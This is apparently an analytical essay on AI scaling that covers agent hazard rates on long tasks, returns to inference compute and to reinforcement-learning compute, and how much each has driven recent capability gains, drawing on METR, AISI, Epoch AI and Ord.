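Reliable checks along the way greatly reduce the compute a long task needs. Suppose a task has ten parts, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting each part right. If it can check only the finished work, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so it does about 10,000 parts on average for each success. If it can check each part and repeat the ones that fail, it needs about two tries per part, or 20 in all. In general, for *n* parts that each succeed with probability *q*, the expected work is *n*/*q*ⁿ with a check only at the end and *n*/*q* with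 a check after every part. Real tasks rarely divide so cleanly, and real checks are sometimes wrong. But the gap between the two formulas grows exponentially with the length of the task, so weak self-checking that only wastes some compute on a short task can make a long one impractical.

### How failures accumulate on long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple mathematical model of this accumulation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had tested agents on research-engineering tasks and recorded how long people took over the same tasks. Ord could explain the agents' results by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. If *t* is the time a person would need and λ is the failure rate, or *hazard rate*, the chance of success is

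*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so each agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Call this 50% horizon *T*. Since exp(−λ*T*) = 0.5, λ equals ln 2/*T*, and the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is

ln(1/0.8)/λ ≈ 0.32 *T*.

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

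The constant rate turned out to be only an approximation. In a later post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the rate probably falls with the length of the task. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard generalisation with one extra parameter, κ:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original formula, and when κ is below 1, the hazard rate declines. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost to run, Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows how much the value of κ changes the predicted success rates.

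| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 1% | 9% |

A lower κ means agents are better at very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse at short ones. The 80% horizon shrinks from 0.32 *T* to 0.28 *T* when κ is 0.9, and to 0.15 *T* when it is 0.6.

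OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a declining hazard rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so a constant hazard rate would imply a success rate of 46% squared, or about 21%. For March, the estimated success rate on the shorter tasks was 23%, which would imply about 5% on the longer ones, but OpenAI's estimate was 13%. This is a rough check, because the two groups may contain different kinds of work and researchers may give agents long tasks only when those look manageable.

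An agent's measured hazard rate can decline even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the kinds of task in a test and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls quickly at first, as it fails tasks of the first kind, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks of the second kind. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* overlooks this when it concludes that dividing a long plan among several agents is always worse than having one agent retry it, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. That conclusion holds only if a single agent becomes more reliable as it works.

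Ord's formula relates success to the length of a task and has no term for compute. An agent that works longer without finding its mistakes gains nothing from a bigger budget. But if it spends the extra compute checking and correcting its steps, its failure rate λ falls, and halving λ doubles the length of task it can complete at any given success rate. Testing premise 2 therefore requires running the same agent on the same tasks with different compute budgets.

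### Token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More test-time compute, more capability* that agents' success on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the token budget for each task. Agents needed large budgets to solve around 8% of the tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts those budgets at more than 10 million tokens. The newest models were still improving above 100 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success by about 25%.

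The gains depended on the kind of work. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can test its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and does little where feedback is missing or late. Generating more tokens is also only one way to use more compute. The underlying research paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also compared repeated submissions, outside feedback and parallel attempts. Repeated submissions helped on most benchmarks, while the value of the other methods varied.

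AISI tested each model at several compute budgets, so its curves separate the effect of compute from the effect of a better model. More compute improved results, and newer models did better than older ones at the same budget. Newer models also gained more from additional compute, so the gap between old and new widened as budgets grew. This supports the view that training determines how much a model can do with its inference compute.

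AISI also compared the tokens agents used with the time a human expert would need, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's summary, a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's task takes billions. Token use grows much faster than task length, since a task sixty times as long takes about a thousand times the tokens. This is what Redwood Research calls larger tasks using more compute, not inference scaling, but it indicates how much compute premise 2 has to cover. If a week's work takes billions of tokens, a curve that is still rising at 100 million reaches less than a tenth of the amount needed. Better models may need fewer tokens for the same work.

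*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reaches a less favourable conclusion. It plots benchmark scores against the number of tokens used and finds that performance levels off past a certain number. Its main line joins the averages of the ten best models in each range of token use. Each average can include different models, so the line does not show how any one model would perform with more compute. AISI's design is better suited to that question, and its HealthBench result confirms that plateaus occur.

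### A few hundred dollars per unsolved problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked ones he considered important and difficult. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

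GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) emphasise in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every model faced the same problems under the same budget, so Astra's lead did not come from spending more. Epoch ran Astra on the two problems several more times, and it solved them in all ten attempts, which suggests that the original successes were not luck.

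Epoch also tried Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Over all attempts, including the original run, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut off each of those attempts before it succeeded. The original run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so about eleven times the spending raised the number of solved problems only from two to five. If Ord's pattern from easier tests had held, with ten times the compute multiplying the odds of success by four, about eight would have been solved. Another 172 attempts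 on the other 63 problems solved none of them.

Epoch changed the agent set-up as well as the budget and did not try every problem equally often, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of inference scaling. Epoch says that a systematic test remains to be done. Some of the compute also went into writing proofs in Lean, which can be harder than finding them. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore have found the right idea for one of the unsolved problems and run out of money while formalising it.

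By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. These results show that more of the problems were within reach than Epoch's runs suggested. A better model, a larger budget or a different method could each explain the difference, so the results are little evidence for or against premise 2 unless OpenAI discloses how much compute each proof took.

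### Plotting scores against compute

In June 2026, Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had expected o3's progress to continue, proposed changing how model performance is reported. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he discussed his essay criticising the usual table of benchmark scores for ignoring how long a model is allowed to think. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues for publishing a curve of performance against compute instead of a single number. He also wants developers' safety frameworks to account for what a model can do with a realistically large compute budget, since a test that stops early may miss a dangerous ability.

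Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the budget. If model A scores 40% at $1 per task and 50% at $10, while model B scores 30% and 55%, a table based on $1 puts A ahead but one based on $10 puts B ahead. When both curves are on one chart, the vertical gap at any budget shows the difference between the models, and the rise along each curve shows what more compute adds. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators compare generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

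METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, accepts the criticism of using one score at a fixed budget when models continue to improve at high spending. It considers one such score sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a low budget. Running 100 tasks at $10,000 each costs $1 million and gives only one point on one model's curve of score against spending, so evaluators will often have to stop while the curve is still rising.

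Readers could not identify compute extrapolation from even a complete curve unless the developer marked on it how much compute the model had used per task in training. Tillman thinks laboratories probably track this already. If they published it, outsiders could see whether a model was improving beyond the compute levels used in training or repeating something it had practised, and so judge how safely they could extend its curve to untried budgets.

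## What reinforcement learning adds and how fast its returns fall

Each model's curve of performance against inference compute eventually flattens. Under Premise 3, RL training will keep producing new models whose curves flatten later and at a higher level. AISI's comparison of older and newer models fits this, but RL also takes compute, and it could become too expensive to scale much further even if it still improves performance.

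### The training loop

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical training loop. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each problem, it then subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions from each solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The loop repeats with new problems.

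If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It also learns nothing if all 16 are right. When a model can solve a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct solution about 15% of the time. When it can solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.16%. RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

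Reinforcement learning (RL) also yields little information for the compute it uses. The model may generate 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it can learn something from every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction.

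### Better answers and longer ones

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length and teach the model to use a longer chain of thought well. Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same length, Sonnet 3.6 scored only slightly below the trend line for Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 3.7 could also use chains about 30 times as long, which accounted for most of its advantage.

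Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. But getting the headline results could cost 30 times as much per answer as running the older model.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from, all of which could already reason at length. RL tended to shorten answers when the token limit in training was tight and lengthen them when it was generous. When Yang allowed only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from changes in how often models finished before the limit. Yang then selected problems on which the RL models did better at 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% to the starting models' 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems. In these cases RL had mainly saved inference compute, since a user could have got the same result by letting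 the starting model think for longer.

### Ord's estimate from the o1 charts

In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts to compare the returns to RL and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from 20% to 80%. The slope for RL was therefore roughly half as steep.

On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means that the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. If a certain gain needs *I* times the inference compute, it needs about

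*I*²

times the RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times the RL compute instead of 100 times the inference compute. For a smaller gain, ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference compute. In terms of odds, ten times the RL compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2, compared with 4 for inference compute.

Ord checked this against OpenAI's later models. A chart from the o3 launch shows the score on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about 21-fold, slightly more than the 16-fold rise his rule predicts. The check is only partly independent, because o1 accounts for three of the four orders of magnitude of compute.

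Ord also compared the models' token use. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord had no published figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. Other differences between successive models, such as better training data, could also reduce token use by the same amount.

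### Why RL was nearly free at first

The early increases in RL compute were cheap because RL was such a small part of training. If RL uses *r* times as much compute as pre-training, then multiplying it by ten multiplies the total training compute by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pre-training compute | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
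|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The second row corresponds to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. According to Khatri and colleagues, its RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The fourth row corresponds to a chart that the AI company xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, suggesting that it had spent about as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were close. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL, after which increases would no longer be cheap.

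Spending more on RL can still make sense for a while after that point. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training, half of it on RL, and $3 billion on running the model. Increasing RL tenfold would cost an extra $4.5 billion, while getting the same gain from three times as many tokens per answer would cost an extra $6 billion. But the next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $45 billion, which would be far too expensive.

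### A million times the compute for one GPT-sized step

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased pre-training compute about 100-fold with each generation. To estimate how much more RL compute would bring a similar improvement, Ord started from earlier estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold matches increasing training compute about 100-fold. Squaring 1,000 gives a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. If RL already accounts for at least half of training compute, the total has to grow by nearly as much. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that scaling RL alone could not feasibly deliver even one more improvement like those between GPT generations.

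The figure is very sensitive to its inputs. At the upper end of Forethought's range, where ten times the inference compute is worth ten times the pre-training compute, a GPT-sized step would take 10,000 times the RL compute. At the lower end, where it is worth only three times the pre-training compute, the step would take more than 200 million times the RL compute. The estimate also assumes that the o1 line stays straight over six orders of magnitude, that other subjects behave like competition mathematics, and that neither the RL method nor the pre-trained model improves in the meantime. The last assumption is particularly doubtful because laboratories constantly work on both.

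### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and that Ord read his slopes off a few points. A later version of the charts, reproduced in Ord's paper, partly answers the first objection because it has relative numbers on the axes, which confirm that both cover about a factor of 100. The second objection stands, and outsiders still don't know what else changed during training.

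Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms can make the RL curve steeper. It cites Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL training method, whose curve was more than twice as steep as that of the older GRPO method. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its curve, RL would match inference scaling, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. A slope 1.5 times as steep would reduce the figure to about 460 times. Epoch AI cautions that the ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs and not directly comparable. But it thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when RL was a small share of the total cost, and that laboratories have probably improved it considerably since.

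The growing length of the model's answers may explain much of the shallow slope. In the discussion that followed his essay, Ord worked through an example based on DeepSeek-R1, whose answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps *n*, the compute for each step grows with *n*, and the total compute *C* grows with *n*². Therefore

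log *n* = ½ log *C* + constant.

If the score rises linearly with log *n*, its slope against log *C* is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. The low information content of RL cannot explain the slope by itself, because a constant-factor loss of efficiency would shift the line to the right without flattening it. A developer could keep the slope steeper by limiting the length of answers, but the model would then get less practice at long chains of thought, which Ord thinks provide most of RL's benefit.

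Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, objected that comparing slopes misses the main reason for doing RL. Every model's inference curve eventually flattens, and RL raises the level at which it does. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than its pre-trained version, so he asked whether Ord would expect that version to match Grok 4 if it had 100 times the inference compute. Ord replied that he had accounted for this effect, since RL teaches models to use longer chains of thought, but that users then have to pay for them. Epoch AI similarly says RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute could achieve before, largely by letting the model work productively for longer.

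The 10,000 figure therefore applies only to scores that more thinking can still raise. If a task remains out of reach after a model's inference curve has flattened, more thinking would not help, so it cannot be compared with more RL in this way. Kokotajlo expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last. Ord's charts cannot settle whether he was right, because they show scores on tests that were already within reach.

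### Fitted curves for RL training

Khatri and colleagues provide better data on how RL scales, though from much smaller models than OpenAI's. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments in which they varied the training method. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they fitted the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*(*C*) is the success rate after RL compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets the curve's steepness. The success rate is for 1,000 problems held out from the training dataset.

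In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that developers can forecast the effect of doubling compute, at least on problems like those in training.

The same experiments show that gains from RL on a fixed set of problems can level off quickly. In one comparison *B* was about 2, which means that a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, and another tenfold increase adds nearly all of the remaining 10%. The curve in OpenAI's charts was much longer and flatter, perhaps because OpenAI trained on a larger and more varied set of problems. To keep improving a model over many orders of magnitude of compute, a laboratory probably has to keep finding new problems for it.

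The ceiling *A* also depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of one method differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at first ended up with lower ceilings. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, which supports Kokotajlo's point that the early slope can be misleading. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

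Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how RL depends on the pre-training before it. They trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, the success rate rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute:

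*R* = *R*_ref + *b* · log₁₀(*C*/*C*_ref),

where *R*_ref is the success rate at a reference amount of compute, *C*_ref. A model that had predicted human moves better after pre-training almost always had a higher *R*_ref. The slope *b* was also steeper for models that had trained on more games. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same two patterns.

If large models behave similarly, RL's returns aren't fixed at the rate Ord measured. More pre-training would make each unit of RL more productive, and a shortage of text for pre-training would hold back RL as well. Shen and colleagues also calculated the best split of compute between pre-training and RL for their 20-million-parameter model, and found that RL's share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. These percentages are unlikely to apply to large language models, but the trend suggests that giving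 RL a growing share of compute is a reasonable response to larger budgets.

The fitted curves cannot yet show where the gains will end. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the straight line and the curve with a ceiling to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. The two curves were often almost identical over the range used for fitting. When the runs were continued to nearly twice the compute, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. If doubling the compute is enough to make the two curves diverge, an extrapolation over a factor of a million is at best a rough guess, whether it is an optimistic one or Ord's.

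### New abilities or more frequent old ones

RL might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to give right answers it already gave occasionally. In the second case, pre-training would limit what RL can achieve. Researchers test this by giving the original and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer.

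*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence for the second possibility. It tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

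Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. A simple explanation is that training can reward only solutions that the model produces, and as it makes the common ones more likely, the rare ones become rarer.

Even if this limit holds, RL still has a lot of room to improve models. On one mathematics test, Yue and colleagues found that the best RL method's single-attempt success rate was more than 40 points below the original model's coverage with 256 attempts. Closing that gap would be very useful, because users wouldn't need a way to pick the right answer out of 256. Distillation raised coverage, so a model can learn new kinds of reasoning from a stronger teacher. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL training would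 change their result.

Later tests of similar models on mathematics mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang counted only problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight attempts. These problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the RL-trained models' scores on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted after Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. Most of these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

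Some evidence on the other side comes from tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then that person's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the RL-trained model solved 81 and the original model 77. The RL-trained model solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third model, trained to imitate correct examples for the same 200 training questions, solved 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that this third model missed and missed one that it solved, a difference less likely to be due to chance. On mathematics without the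 tool, the original and RL-trained models both solved 84 of 100 problems.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the original model's best from 16. But 16 attempts are too few to show what the original model can't do, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the RL-trained ones.

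Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts and found that RL's effect on coverage depended on the task. Coverage usually fell in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, it rose from 34% to 51%, although the RL training had used only mathematics problems. RL reduced the number of different strategies the model used for a question, yet 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. Some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample from the original model.

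Shen and colleagues studied chess, where they could calculate how likely the model was to choose each move. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A move with a 4% chance would already appear about four times in a hundred attempts, so even here RL did not create an ability from nothing.

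On long tasks, the distinction between new abilities and more reliable old ones matters less. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 12% of the time. RL can therefore make a long task achievable in practice without teaching the model any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds new lines of reasoning by making models more reliable at subtasks they can already solve. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned through RL to combine skills in ways they had not managed before.

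The model still has to learn those steps somewhere. With one success in a million attempts, RL on the whole task would almost never produce a reward. The developer has to begin with shorter tasks, reward progress along the way, or start from a better pre-trained model. This fits a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which calls the dispute unresolved but suggests that RL may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what a model can already do. RL can then extend that limit if developers keep supplying tasks just beyond it and a way to check the results.

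## Which kind of scaling contributes most

People who call inference scaling the dominant scaling law may mean that it produced the largest share of recent gains, that it gives the largest improvement for the next unit of compute, or that it has the most room left to grow. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a method could have produced most of last year's progress and now be nearly exhausted, or have contributed little so far because laboratories have only just begun to scale it.

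### From Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Claude Sonnet 3.7

Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. He attributed Sonnet 3.7's lead at equal output length to RL and the rest of its improvement to longer thinking.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
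| A practice version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord had to assume that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic had improved the underlying model between the two, RL's share would be even smaller. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared the same two models and credited about half of the gain to RL and half to longer answers. They measured RL's contribution by switching off Sonnet 3.7's thinking. But the model still wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so part of the gain they credited to RL also came from longer answers.

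The split also depends on the order in which the two changes are added. Ord added RL first and length second. Suppose that Sonnet 3.6, without any further RL, would have gained only 5 points on MATH from writing 30 times as much. If length were added first, longer thinking would then account for 5 of the 34 points, or 15% instead of 82%, and RL would account for the other 29. Ord's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they include Sonnet 3.6 at only one length. If the model needed RL to make use of long chains of thought, most of the gain comes from combining the two, and any division of it is partly arbitrary.

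### Models compared at equal budgets

Ord was partly answering two critics. By his account, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety held that RL makes models much better at the same token budget, while Josh You of Epoch AI held that the increase in tokens was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. The Sonnet comparison is evidence against Hendrycks's view for one early reasoning model, but it can't test Josh You's claim about the generations that followed.

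Later models fit the critics' view better. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. This improvement did not come from longer thinking, though some of it may have come from a better pre-trained model rather than from RL. GPT-5.2's tokens were also more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

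McFadyen and colleagues made a more careful comparison of models available by mid-2026. They gave every model the same budget on a given benchmark, between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model could summarise its earlier work when the text grew past 130,000 tokens, and could submit up to 999 answers. An attempt ended if another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Newer models already led at small budgets, which shows improvement that doesn't depend on longer thinking. Their lead widened at larger budgets, and this further gain does depend on longer thinking. However, a larger model does more computation for each token, so equal token budgets don't mean equal compute.

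Another way to hold spending fixed is to measure it against the cost of human labour. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at about the same fraction of what a human would cost. But it thought some advances, such as those behind the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on much more compute relative to that cost.

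A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, used METR's data to test whether models have improved mainly by spending more relative to human cost. For tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, successful runs by current leading models cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage had not risen as models improved. The post then counted a task as completed only if the run stayed under a spending limit, and tried limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost. Time horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every limit. If higher relative spending had been the main source of improvement, the strictest limit should have slowed the trend.

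The cost estimates are rough, because they rely on total token counts and average prices, and the models may have succeeded mostly on the cheaper tasks. Still, they support the same conclusion as the comparisons at equal budgets. Longer thinking accounts for most of the jump to the first reasoning models if one counts as Ord does, but the case that it drove the progress since then is much weaker.

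### Why progress sped up in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of RL. The match is loose, because the April acceleration came five months before OpenAI released o1.

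A later analysis by Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models. Since September 2024 the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The difference of 8 points is more than half of the total, but it can't all be attributed to longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that more inference compute, heavier use of RL and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another. Laboratories have also had good reason to turn their best pre-trained models into reasoning models. If they did, the figure of 6 points understates what pre-training contributed.

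Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. But the limit on submissions also restricts inference compute, so this result doesn't separate the effects of RL training and inference compute either.

Popst, commenting on Epoch AI's analysis, proposed that the acceleration is temporary because laboratories were scaling up expensive methods, RL and inference, from very low levels. On this view, progress should slow once these methods take up large parts of the budget. Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year shows no slowdown so far. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI assistance had about doubled the pace of progress at one laboratory. But Popst argued that the acceleration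 began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up researchers, so AI assistance can't explain how it started.

The acceleration might also be an artefact of measurement. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y…*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Researchers also design benchmarks with current models in mind. If they began writing more mathematics and programming tests in 2024, when models were improving fastest at those subjects, both the index and METR's time horizons could rise faster without a matching change in general ability. The slower early trend also depends partly on Epoch AI's estimates for models from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises treating with caution.

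### The exchange rate between training and inference

To compare returns, researchers ask how much extra inference compute would replace a given increase in training compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game by self-play. An AlphaZero player uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, so a larger search uses more inference compute. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions.

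On a 9-by-9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the inference compute. The relation was a straight line on logarithmic axes, so replacing an *F*-fold increase in training compute takes

15^(log₁₀ *F*)

times the inference compute. For a hundredfold increase in training this is 15², or 225.

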